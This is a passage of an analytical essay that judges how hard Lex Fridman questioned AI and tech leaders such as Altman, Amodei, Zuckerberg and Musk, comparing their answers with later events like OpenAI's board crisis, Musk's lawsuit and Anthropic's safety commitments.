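Fridman's technical questions produced better information than his questions about the company. Shortly before the one-hour mark, he noted that GPT-4 spends about the same amount of computation on each word fragment it produces, and asked whether there was room for slower thinking. Altman expected "a new paradigm" for that. Fridman then asked about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project. "We are not ready to talk about that," Altman said (01:03:16). Fridman replied that this meant there was something to talk about, and Altman said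 that OpenAI was pursuing better reasoning but had not "cracked the code yet". The exchange gave attentive listeners early notice of o1, a model that works through hard problems at length before it answers, which OpenAI released six months later, in September 2024.

Altman's reply about GPT-5 has also held up. He said he didn't know when it would come out, but that OpenAI would release an "amazing new model" that year under some name, and that other important releases would come first (01:06:15). GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. Fridman was less careful when he said Altman had tweeted about needing $7 trillion for computing. Altman correctly replied that he hadn't (01:09:41). The figure came from press reports about Altman's fundraising plans, and Fridman made it easy to deny by attributing it to a tweet.

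Near the end, Fridman asked his best question, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" (01:37:59). Altman paused, then talked for almost three minutes. He said that no single person should control OpenAI or AGI and that governments needed to set rules. He admitted that although the board could legally fire him, "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own. He said it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could simply remove him.

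In 2023 Altman told Fridman that the nonprofit was fully in charge and that he neither had nor wanted control of the board. A year later he conceded that the board's most important power had failed when the directors used it. That concession is the strongest evidence in either interview for Fridman's approach, though it's hard to say whether a hostile interviewer would have got it too. Fridman called the answer "really powerful". He noted that a person could "manipulate the masses into overriding the board", which is close to what Altman's critics feared. But he immediately offered the defence himself, describing a "much more positive version" in which the people keep the board from having too much power. He didn't ask Altman what should change so that the next firing would not be reversed.

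Fridman then asked whether Altman feared losing control of AGI itself. Altman said it was not his top worry, and that some safety researchers had become "super-hung up" on a "theatrical" risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*, called that framing "strategically hostile", since "theatrical" makes a serious danger sound like a film plot. The exchange lasted less than a minute and a half, and Fridman then spent more than three and a half minutes on why Altman doesn't use capital letters in his tweets.

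### What came out later

Some of the most serious evidence about the firing was not public in March 2024, so Fridman can't be blamed for missing it. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, told The TED AI Show that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

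The fullest account is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. It drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with Altman's, though they wrote the memos while they worked for him. AI Directory reported that Altman responded in a blog post.

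Fridman asked Altman what Sutskever saw, referring to an internet joke that Sutskever had glimpsed AGI and been frightened by it (00:19:15). Altman answered that nobody had seen AGI, because OpenAI had not built it. That may well have been true, but the memos show that Sutskever's complaint was about Altman. Because Fridman asked about the joke, Altman could answer honestly without discussing the reason for the firing.

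Musk's lawsuit proved more substantial than Fridman supposed. Musk dropped the original complaint in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August, and it went to trial in 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, so the court never answered Fridman's original question of whether Musk had a point. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that the verdict was advisory and that the judge agreed with it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

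Advertising is a milder case. Asked what the "open" in OpenAI meant, Altman said that the company gave people powerful tools for free, as a public good, and "we don't run ads on our free version" (00:28:44). In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT in the United States. Later in the interview, Fridman had asked about advertising directly (01:20:13), and Altman said that he "kind of" hated ads and believed OpenAI could pay for its computing without them. When Fridman said he wouldn't want to rule them out completely, Altman replied, "I'm not saying that", and called his view a bias. Fridman's follow-up got that qualification on the record, and it makes it unfair to accuse Altman of breaking a promise. His forecast about paying for computing without ads looks weaker. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which came out before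 GPT-5, already had whether OpenAI should have an advertising product as one of its main topics.

### Could anyone have got more?

Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentary on AI, went through the 2024 interview almost minute by minute. He wrote that Fridman "overperformed, asking harder questions than I expected", and got many answers that seemed genuine. He described a podcaster's task as getting the best interviews possible while guests still agree to appear, and thought this one might be close to the best that someone with Fridman's skills could do. He also thought two hours with Dwarkesh Patel, who is known for detailed technical questions, would have been "far more juicy", but Altman was friends with Fridman, was willing to talk to him, and would probably come back.

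Commenters disagreed about the interview. One on the forum LessWrong said that Fridman had "asked all the right questions". Another, who admitted to only skipping through the recording, complained that Altman spoke as if everyone already agreed that the board had behaved badly, and that Fridman helped him by "asking easy questions". The full transcript supports this complaint. A reader of Zvi's newsletter was angry for the opposite reason, and thought it insulting to ask Altman about friendship with a man who was suing him.

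Mowshowitz's verdict depends on the access trade-off, and Altman's own behaviour gives some reason to doubt that it was so strict. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) notes that Altman cooperated with The New Yorker, giving Farrow and Marantz numerous interviews for an article about whether anyone could trust him. The comparison is imperfect, because a podcast episode can't happen without Altman, while Farrow and Marantz were going to publish whether he talked or not, so he had good reason to give his side. Farrow said, in a thread quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, that the pair had spoken to more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents.

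But Fridman didn't need that kind of leverage to ask about a sentence in a press release. Altman had already spent twenty minutes on the firing and complained about it only mildly. One more question might have put him off returning, but Fridman didn't ask it, and Altman still had not been back by August 2026.

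## The Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk interviews

The same four checks apply to the interviews with Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Sam Altman had a specific accusation to answer, while the hardest question for Amodei is why his company is building AI if he thinks its misuse could kill millions of people. Zuckerberg and Musk had much longer public records for a host to ask about.

### Dario Amodei and his colleagues

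In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Fridman introduces Claude as a model that is often at the top of the rankings. He calls Amodei and the Anthropic team "outspoken advocates" for taking AI safety very seriously, and he calls Amanda Askell and Chris Olah "brilliant people" (00:01:27). He mentions no criticism of the company.

At 00:20:46 Fridman asked what it takes to win against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Amodei answered by describing a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets a good example and its rivals copy it. He said other companies had set up teams to study the insides of their models after Anthropic did. Fridman never raised the obvious objection that a strong new competitor also pushes its rivals to move faster.

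Fridman also did not ask Amodei about Anthropic's funders or its defence work. By then, Amazon had invested $4 billion in the company and Google had committed $2 billion. In June 2024, Anthropic had loosened its rules to allow some intelligence work for governments. Only four days before the episode came out, it announced a deal with Palantir and Amazon to supply American defence and intelligence agencies, so the interview may already have been recorded.

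Fridman did ask Amodei why he had left OpenAI (01:31:11). Amodei denied that he left because of Microsoft's investment or the sale of products. He talked for almost six minutes about having his own vision, and said of people with a rival vision, "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows?" Fridman could not have known about the memos on Altman that The New Yorker later drew on, but he could have asked whether Amodei had thought anyone at OpenAI was dishonest. Instead he borrowed Amodei's phrase and asked whether Anthropic was a "clean experiment" in AI safety.

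Fridman asked Amodei for the "pros and cons" of SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor had vetoed that September (01:19:36). Amodei spoke for nine minutes without interruption. He said Anthropic had suggested changes and felt "quite positively" about the final version. Fridman replied only, "And come up with something surgical, like you said," and didn't ask what the changes were. In July 2024 Anthropic had asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from suing before any harm occurred. Some supporters of the bill thought these changes weakened it, and Amodei could have explained why he disagreed.

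That long answer still included one of the interview's most useful statements, Amodei's warning that nobody could rely on AI companies to keep their voluntary safety promises without someone watching over them. He had earlier explained Anthropic's voluntary plan, which ties stricter safeguards to tests of what a model can do, and said that under it "you clamp down hard" once a model is shown to be dangerous (01:04:27). In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped the plan's central promise, never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, so readers can now apply Amodei's warning to his own company.

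### Amodei's forecasts

At 02:17:11 Fridman asked when Amodei expected "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Fridman then said Amodei's ideas about biology had made him giddy, and the two agreed about how beautiful the future could be. At 02:18:32 Fridman asked again, "When do you think? Just putting numbers on the table." Amodei complained that people would quote the dates and crop out his caveats. He said that extending the recent curves gave 2026 or 2027, but he thought a mild delay was more likely and did not rule out that it could take a century.

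Fridman's next question assumed the breakthrough would happen. He asked what AI would do first in medicine, and relayed a question from Claude about a biologist's typical day (02:21:15). He didn't ask what result would make Amodei abandon the forecast, or whether the forecast helped Anthropic raise money. But he had tested the reasoning two hours earlier, when he asked where the ceiling was, what might cause a slowdown, and whether the cost of data centres would be the limit (00:12:20 to 00:18:15). Amodei said companies might run out of data, but he would bet against it.

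Several smaller predictions and plans are now easy to check.

| What Amodei said in November 2024 | Time | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models would probably reach 90% on SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, within about a year | 00:19:28 and 02:30:52 | Anthropic's best model scored about 81% in November 2025 |
| Models might well need Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in 2025 | 01:05:44 | Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 |
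| He would worry if nobody had acted on regulation by the end of 2025 | 01:27:49 | California enacted a narrower safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, but Congress passed nothing similar |
| Anthropic still planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus | 00:37:19 | It never did |
| Anthropic wasn't eager to compete with its customers' coding tools, "at least right now", and "maybe never" | 02:35:33 | It released its own, Claude Code, three months later |

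Amodei's forecast of powerful AI still has a year to run. By December 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but people still direct much of the work. About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to guide or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A host who had laughed at Amodei's dates would look foolish today. Asking him how anyone could tell in 2026 whether he had been right would have served listeners better than either laughter or enthusiasm.

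### What the technical hours added

Fridman's conversations with Askell and Olah are the best argument for his format. Askell explained that Anthropic trains Claude's character by having the model write questions that would bring out a chosen trait, answer them, and rank its own answers by how well they show the trait (03:42:02). She also said that a written principle only nudges the model, and that an instruction containing the words "never ever" may just raise the rate of the desired behaviour from 40 to 80 per cent (03:22:54). A reader of Anthropic's published principles could easily mistake them for strict rules, and a five-minute news interview would probably not have corrected that.

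Fridman also put users' complaints to Askell, including one from Reddit that Claude behaved like a "puritanical grandmother" (03:35:53), and she was fairly sympathetic. Later he said he would love an AI system to be able to leave a conversation, and she replied that she could see that happening (04:03:21). In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive chats.

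Olah said that engineers grow neural networks rather than write them, so nobody automatically knows how they work (04:18:02). He said that every vision model has parts that detect curves, and that researchers have found such detectors in monkeys too. At OpenAI, he had also found a neuron for Donald Trump in every network he and his colleagues examined (04:23:49). Other scientists can check these findings, and Olah needed time to explain them.

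Fridman told Askell that someone who asks well-chosen questions, and notices where a reply is weak as well as where it is deep, can learn a great deal that way (03:02:25). He did this well with the two researchers, but he was much less interested in the flaws in Amodei's answers about the company.

### Mark Zuckerberg

The 2022 interview with Zuckerberg is tougher than Fridman's reputation suggests. Olson noted in *Zuckerberg Goes Meta on Metaverse* that it was Zuckerberg's first big interview since a historic fall in Meta's share price. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, Fridman says that critics often hold Zuckerberg to account, "as they should". He then asks for optimism and warns against cynicism.

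About midway through the Zuckerberg interview, Fridman said he would ask some difficult questions. He asked Zuckerberg to make the best case for *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary that accuses social media companies of profiting from anger. Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term interest lay in products people valued. Fridman followed up by pointing out that a lot of what goes viral is still outrage. Zuckerberg answered that research "overwhelmingly" contradicted the popular story, relying heavily on the Stanford economist Matthew Gentzkow. Zuckerberg added that people who stop using social media tend to become more polarised.

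A prepared host could have given a strong reply by citing an experiment that Gentzkow and three colleagues published in 2020. They paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and those who left became less polarised in their views on policy. A study in Bosnia gave Zuckerberg some support, because people who left Facebook there thought worse of other ethnic groups. The evidence was mixed, but listeners heard that it all supported him.

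Fridman also told Zuckerberg that a poll gave him a 54 per cent unfavourable rating, and asked, "Why do you think so many people dislike you? Some even hate you." Few chief executives are asked this so directly. But he then asked why Zuckerberg was "losing the battle" to explain social media's actual impact, assuming that the public had misunderstood it. Zuckerberg said that every controversial decision about what to remove lost Meta support from half the country and gained it little from the other half.

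On harm to teenagers, Fridman raised the strongest known criticism, from Frances Haugen, a former employee who had leaked Meta's internal research and said the company chose profit over the wellbeing of teenage girls. He named Haugen and read out her charge, then Meta's defence that on 11 of 12 problems, girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better rather than worse. He asked Zuckerberg to make Haugen's case. Zuckerberg declined and said the research had covered about 20 measures, with a neutral or good result on 18 or 19. Fridman did not ask why this differed from the count he had just given. He also left out the best-known finding, from a company slide, that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

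Zuckerberg said it was "beyond credibility" that Meta had done the research only to hide it. In response, Fridman complained that the press gets more clicks for negative stories about social media. He then asked, "as a father", about people who had killed themselves, or would, after being bullied online. The question was painful, and Zuckerberg's answer had some substance. He said Meta's systems had sent emergency workers to people at risk in thousands of cases.

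Later evidence makes the missed follow-up look more serious. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta stopped a 2020 study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. Fridman couldn't have known about it, but he could have asked what results Meta had not published.

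When they discussed misinformation, Zuckerberg asked what Fridman would do in his place. Fridman argued at length for free speech, said that Meta should not be the one to define misinformation, and blamed scientists for communicating badly. He spent several minutes advising Zuckerberg, who had nothing to defend during that time. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

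Fridman was easier on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's name for shared virtual worlds. Zuckerberg said he had told his top managers to hold regular meetings in Workrooms, Meta's virtual office, because "this is how people are gonna work in the future". Fridman asked when most people would have their most meaningful experiences in such places, but not how many people already used them. Meta closed the Workrooms app in February 2026. The September 2023 interview in effect demonstrated the same technology. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Mark Zuckerberg*, Fridman begins by saying that the two men are hundreds of miles apart but seem to be in the same room. The recording did show that Meta's lifelike avatars worked, at least with the company's own equipment.

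The June 2023 interview dealt most directly with AI. According to the chapter times in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, it spent over 17 minutes on jiu-jitsu, which both men practise, about 12 on the open release of AI models (from 17:51) and just over six on the risk that AI could end humanity (from 130:50). Zuckerberg had told Fridman in 2022 that open software becomes more secure because outsiders find its faults sooner. He now made much the same case for AI, which gave listeners a real policy argument to judge.

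By July 2025 Zuckerberg had become more guarded about openness, writing that superintelligence would bring "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). This is hardly a broken promise, since the models he had defended releasing openly in 2023 were much weaker. But it shows the value of asking any executive who praises openness at what point they would stop releasing models openly.

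### Elon Musk and the Autopilot study

Fridman's relationship with Musk began with research that favoured Tesla. In April 2019 Fridman and colleagues at MIT published *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, based on video of owners driving their Teslas. The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 35 per cent of them on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and classed 8,682 as responses to tricky situations. They concluded that drivers stayed alert enough to supervise the system.

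Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated machines and has advised the American road safety regulator, called the study "deeply flawed" in Julia Black's Business Insider article. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, said Fridman should submit his work for peer review before seeking press coverage. Fridman blocked her on Twitter. The study later disappeared from MIT's website, though that alone does not prove its findings were wrong.

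However, the drivers were volunteers who knew that cameras were recording them. Road deaths in the United States occur about once every 90 million miles, and the study covered only about 112,000 miles on Autopilot. It could not show whether drivers had the rare lapses of attention that kill people.

Musk noticed the paper and invited Fridman to Tesla's headquarters. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the interview was their first meeting and only the podcast's eighteenth episode. Fridman opened by saying that Tesla had approached him after the paper came out, that he controlled the questions and the editing, and that Tesla had never funded his research. He also said he had never owned a Tesla car or Tesla shares. This addressed the suspicion that Musk had bought him, but not Cummings's objection to the research.

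In that first interview Fridman also disagreed with Musk on the subject Fridman knew best. He thought a camera that watched the driver would make Autopilot safer. Musk said this would soon stop mattering, because by 2020 at the latest human intervention would make the car less safe. Fridman mentioned the disagreement in his introduction, and he turned out to be right. Tesla began using its cabin camera to check drivers' attention in 2021. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States after the regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. That finding is also hard to reconcile with the reassuring conclusion of Fridman's own study.

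### Musk in November 2023

By their fourth interview, Fridman and Musk were friends, and Fridman's questions about Musk's business interests were softer, as in an exchange about China. Fridman noted that Musk manufactures a lot in the United States but also works with China (Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, 00:22:55). Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and depends on the Chinese government's goodwill. Fridman asked what people don't understand about China, "positive just in the culture" (00:23:22). Musk praised its hardworking people, its buildings and its trains, and said the country had historically looked inward. "Well, isn't that a really positive thing", Fridman asked (00:26:01). He did not ask whether the factory affected what Musk felt free to say.

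Fridman got more from Musk on Gaza, where Musk had less at stake. Musk said that Hamas had wanted to provoke an overreaction, and that Israel should kill or imprison its members but also perform "conspicuous acts of kindness", such as running a mobile hospital with a webcam on it all day (00:04:54 to 00:07:31). Fridman's patience was enough to draw out this specific and unexpected proposal.

Fridman and Musk discussed AI just after xAI had launched Grok. Musk said he had long wanted government oversight of AI, with something like a referee. He also leaned towards releasing models openly, perhaps after a delay of some months. Both positions held up reasonably well. xAI published the first Grok model in March 2024, and Amodei told Fridman that November that Musk had tweeted "something positive" about SB 1047 while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft opposed it (01:26:32). On Autopilot, Fridman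 openly admired how far Tesla's engineers had come. Musk's 2019 forecast was then nearly three years overdue, and Fridman was well placed to bring it up because he had argued with Musk about it at the time.

### Don Lemon's interview

In March 2024 the former CNN anchor Don Lemon interviewed Musk for a new show he was about to launch on X, Musk's social network. Lemon asked about hate speech on X, Musk's views on diversity programmes, and his ketamine use. Musk said he had a prescription and took a small amount about every other week. He also discussed a recent meeting with Trump. When Lemon pressed him about hateful posts, Musk said he did not have to answer reporters' questions and had agreed to talk only because Lemon's show was on his platform.

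Musk cancelled Lemon's deal with X hours after the recording. Lemon published the interview anyway and later sued. This is the clearest case of the access trade-off involving any of Fridman's AI guests, because Musk punished an interviewer who pressed him but gave Fridman a fifth interview that August. However, Lemon also had a business contract to lose, and Fridman does not depend on Musk for income in that way.

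Lemon learned more about Musk's conduct in an hour than Fridman did in two, but much less about AI. Lemon also spent part of the hour arguing over whether his questions were fair. Fridman's calm manner might have avoided that argument, and he had enough goodwill with Musk to ask about hate speech or drug use at least once.

### Demis Hassabis and Jensen Huang

The pattern largely holds in the two later interviews. In July 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke at length about science and video games. When Fridman asked him how likely AI was to end in catastrophe, Hassabis declined to give a number but called the risk "non-negligible". In 2026 Fridman asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia how far off AGI was, and defined it unusually concretely, as an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said AGI had already arrived, but also that 100,000 such AI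 agents had zero chance of building Nvidia. Fridman's precise question made it clear how much Huang's claim depended on the definition. Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, so he gains from bold claims about AI even more directly than Amodei does.
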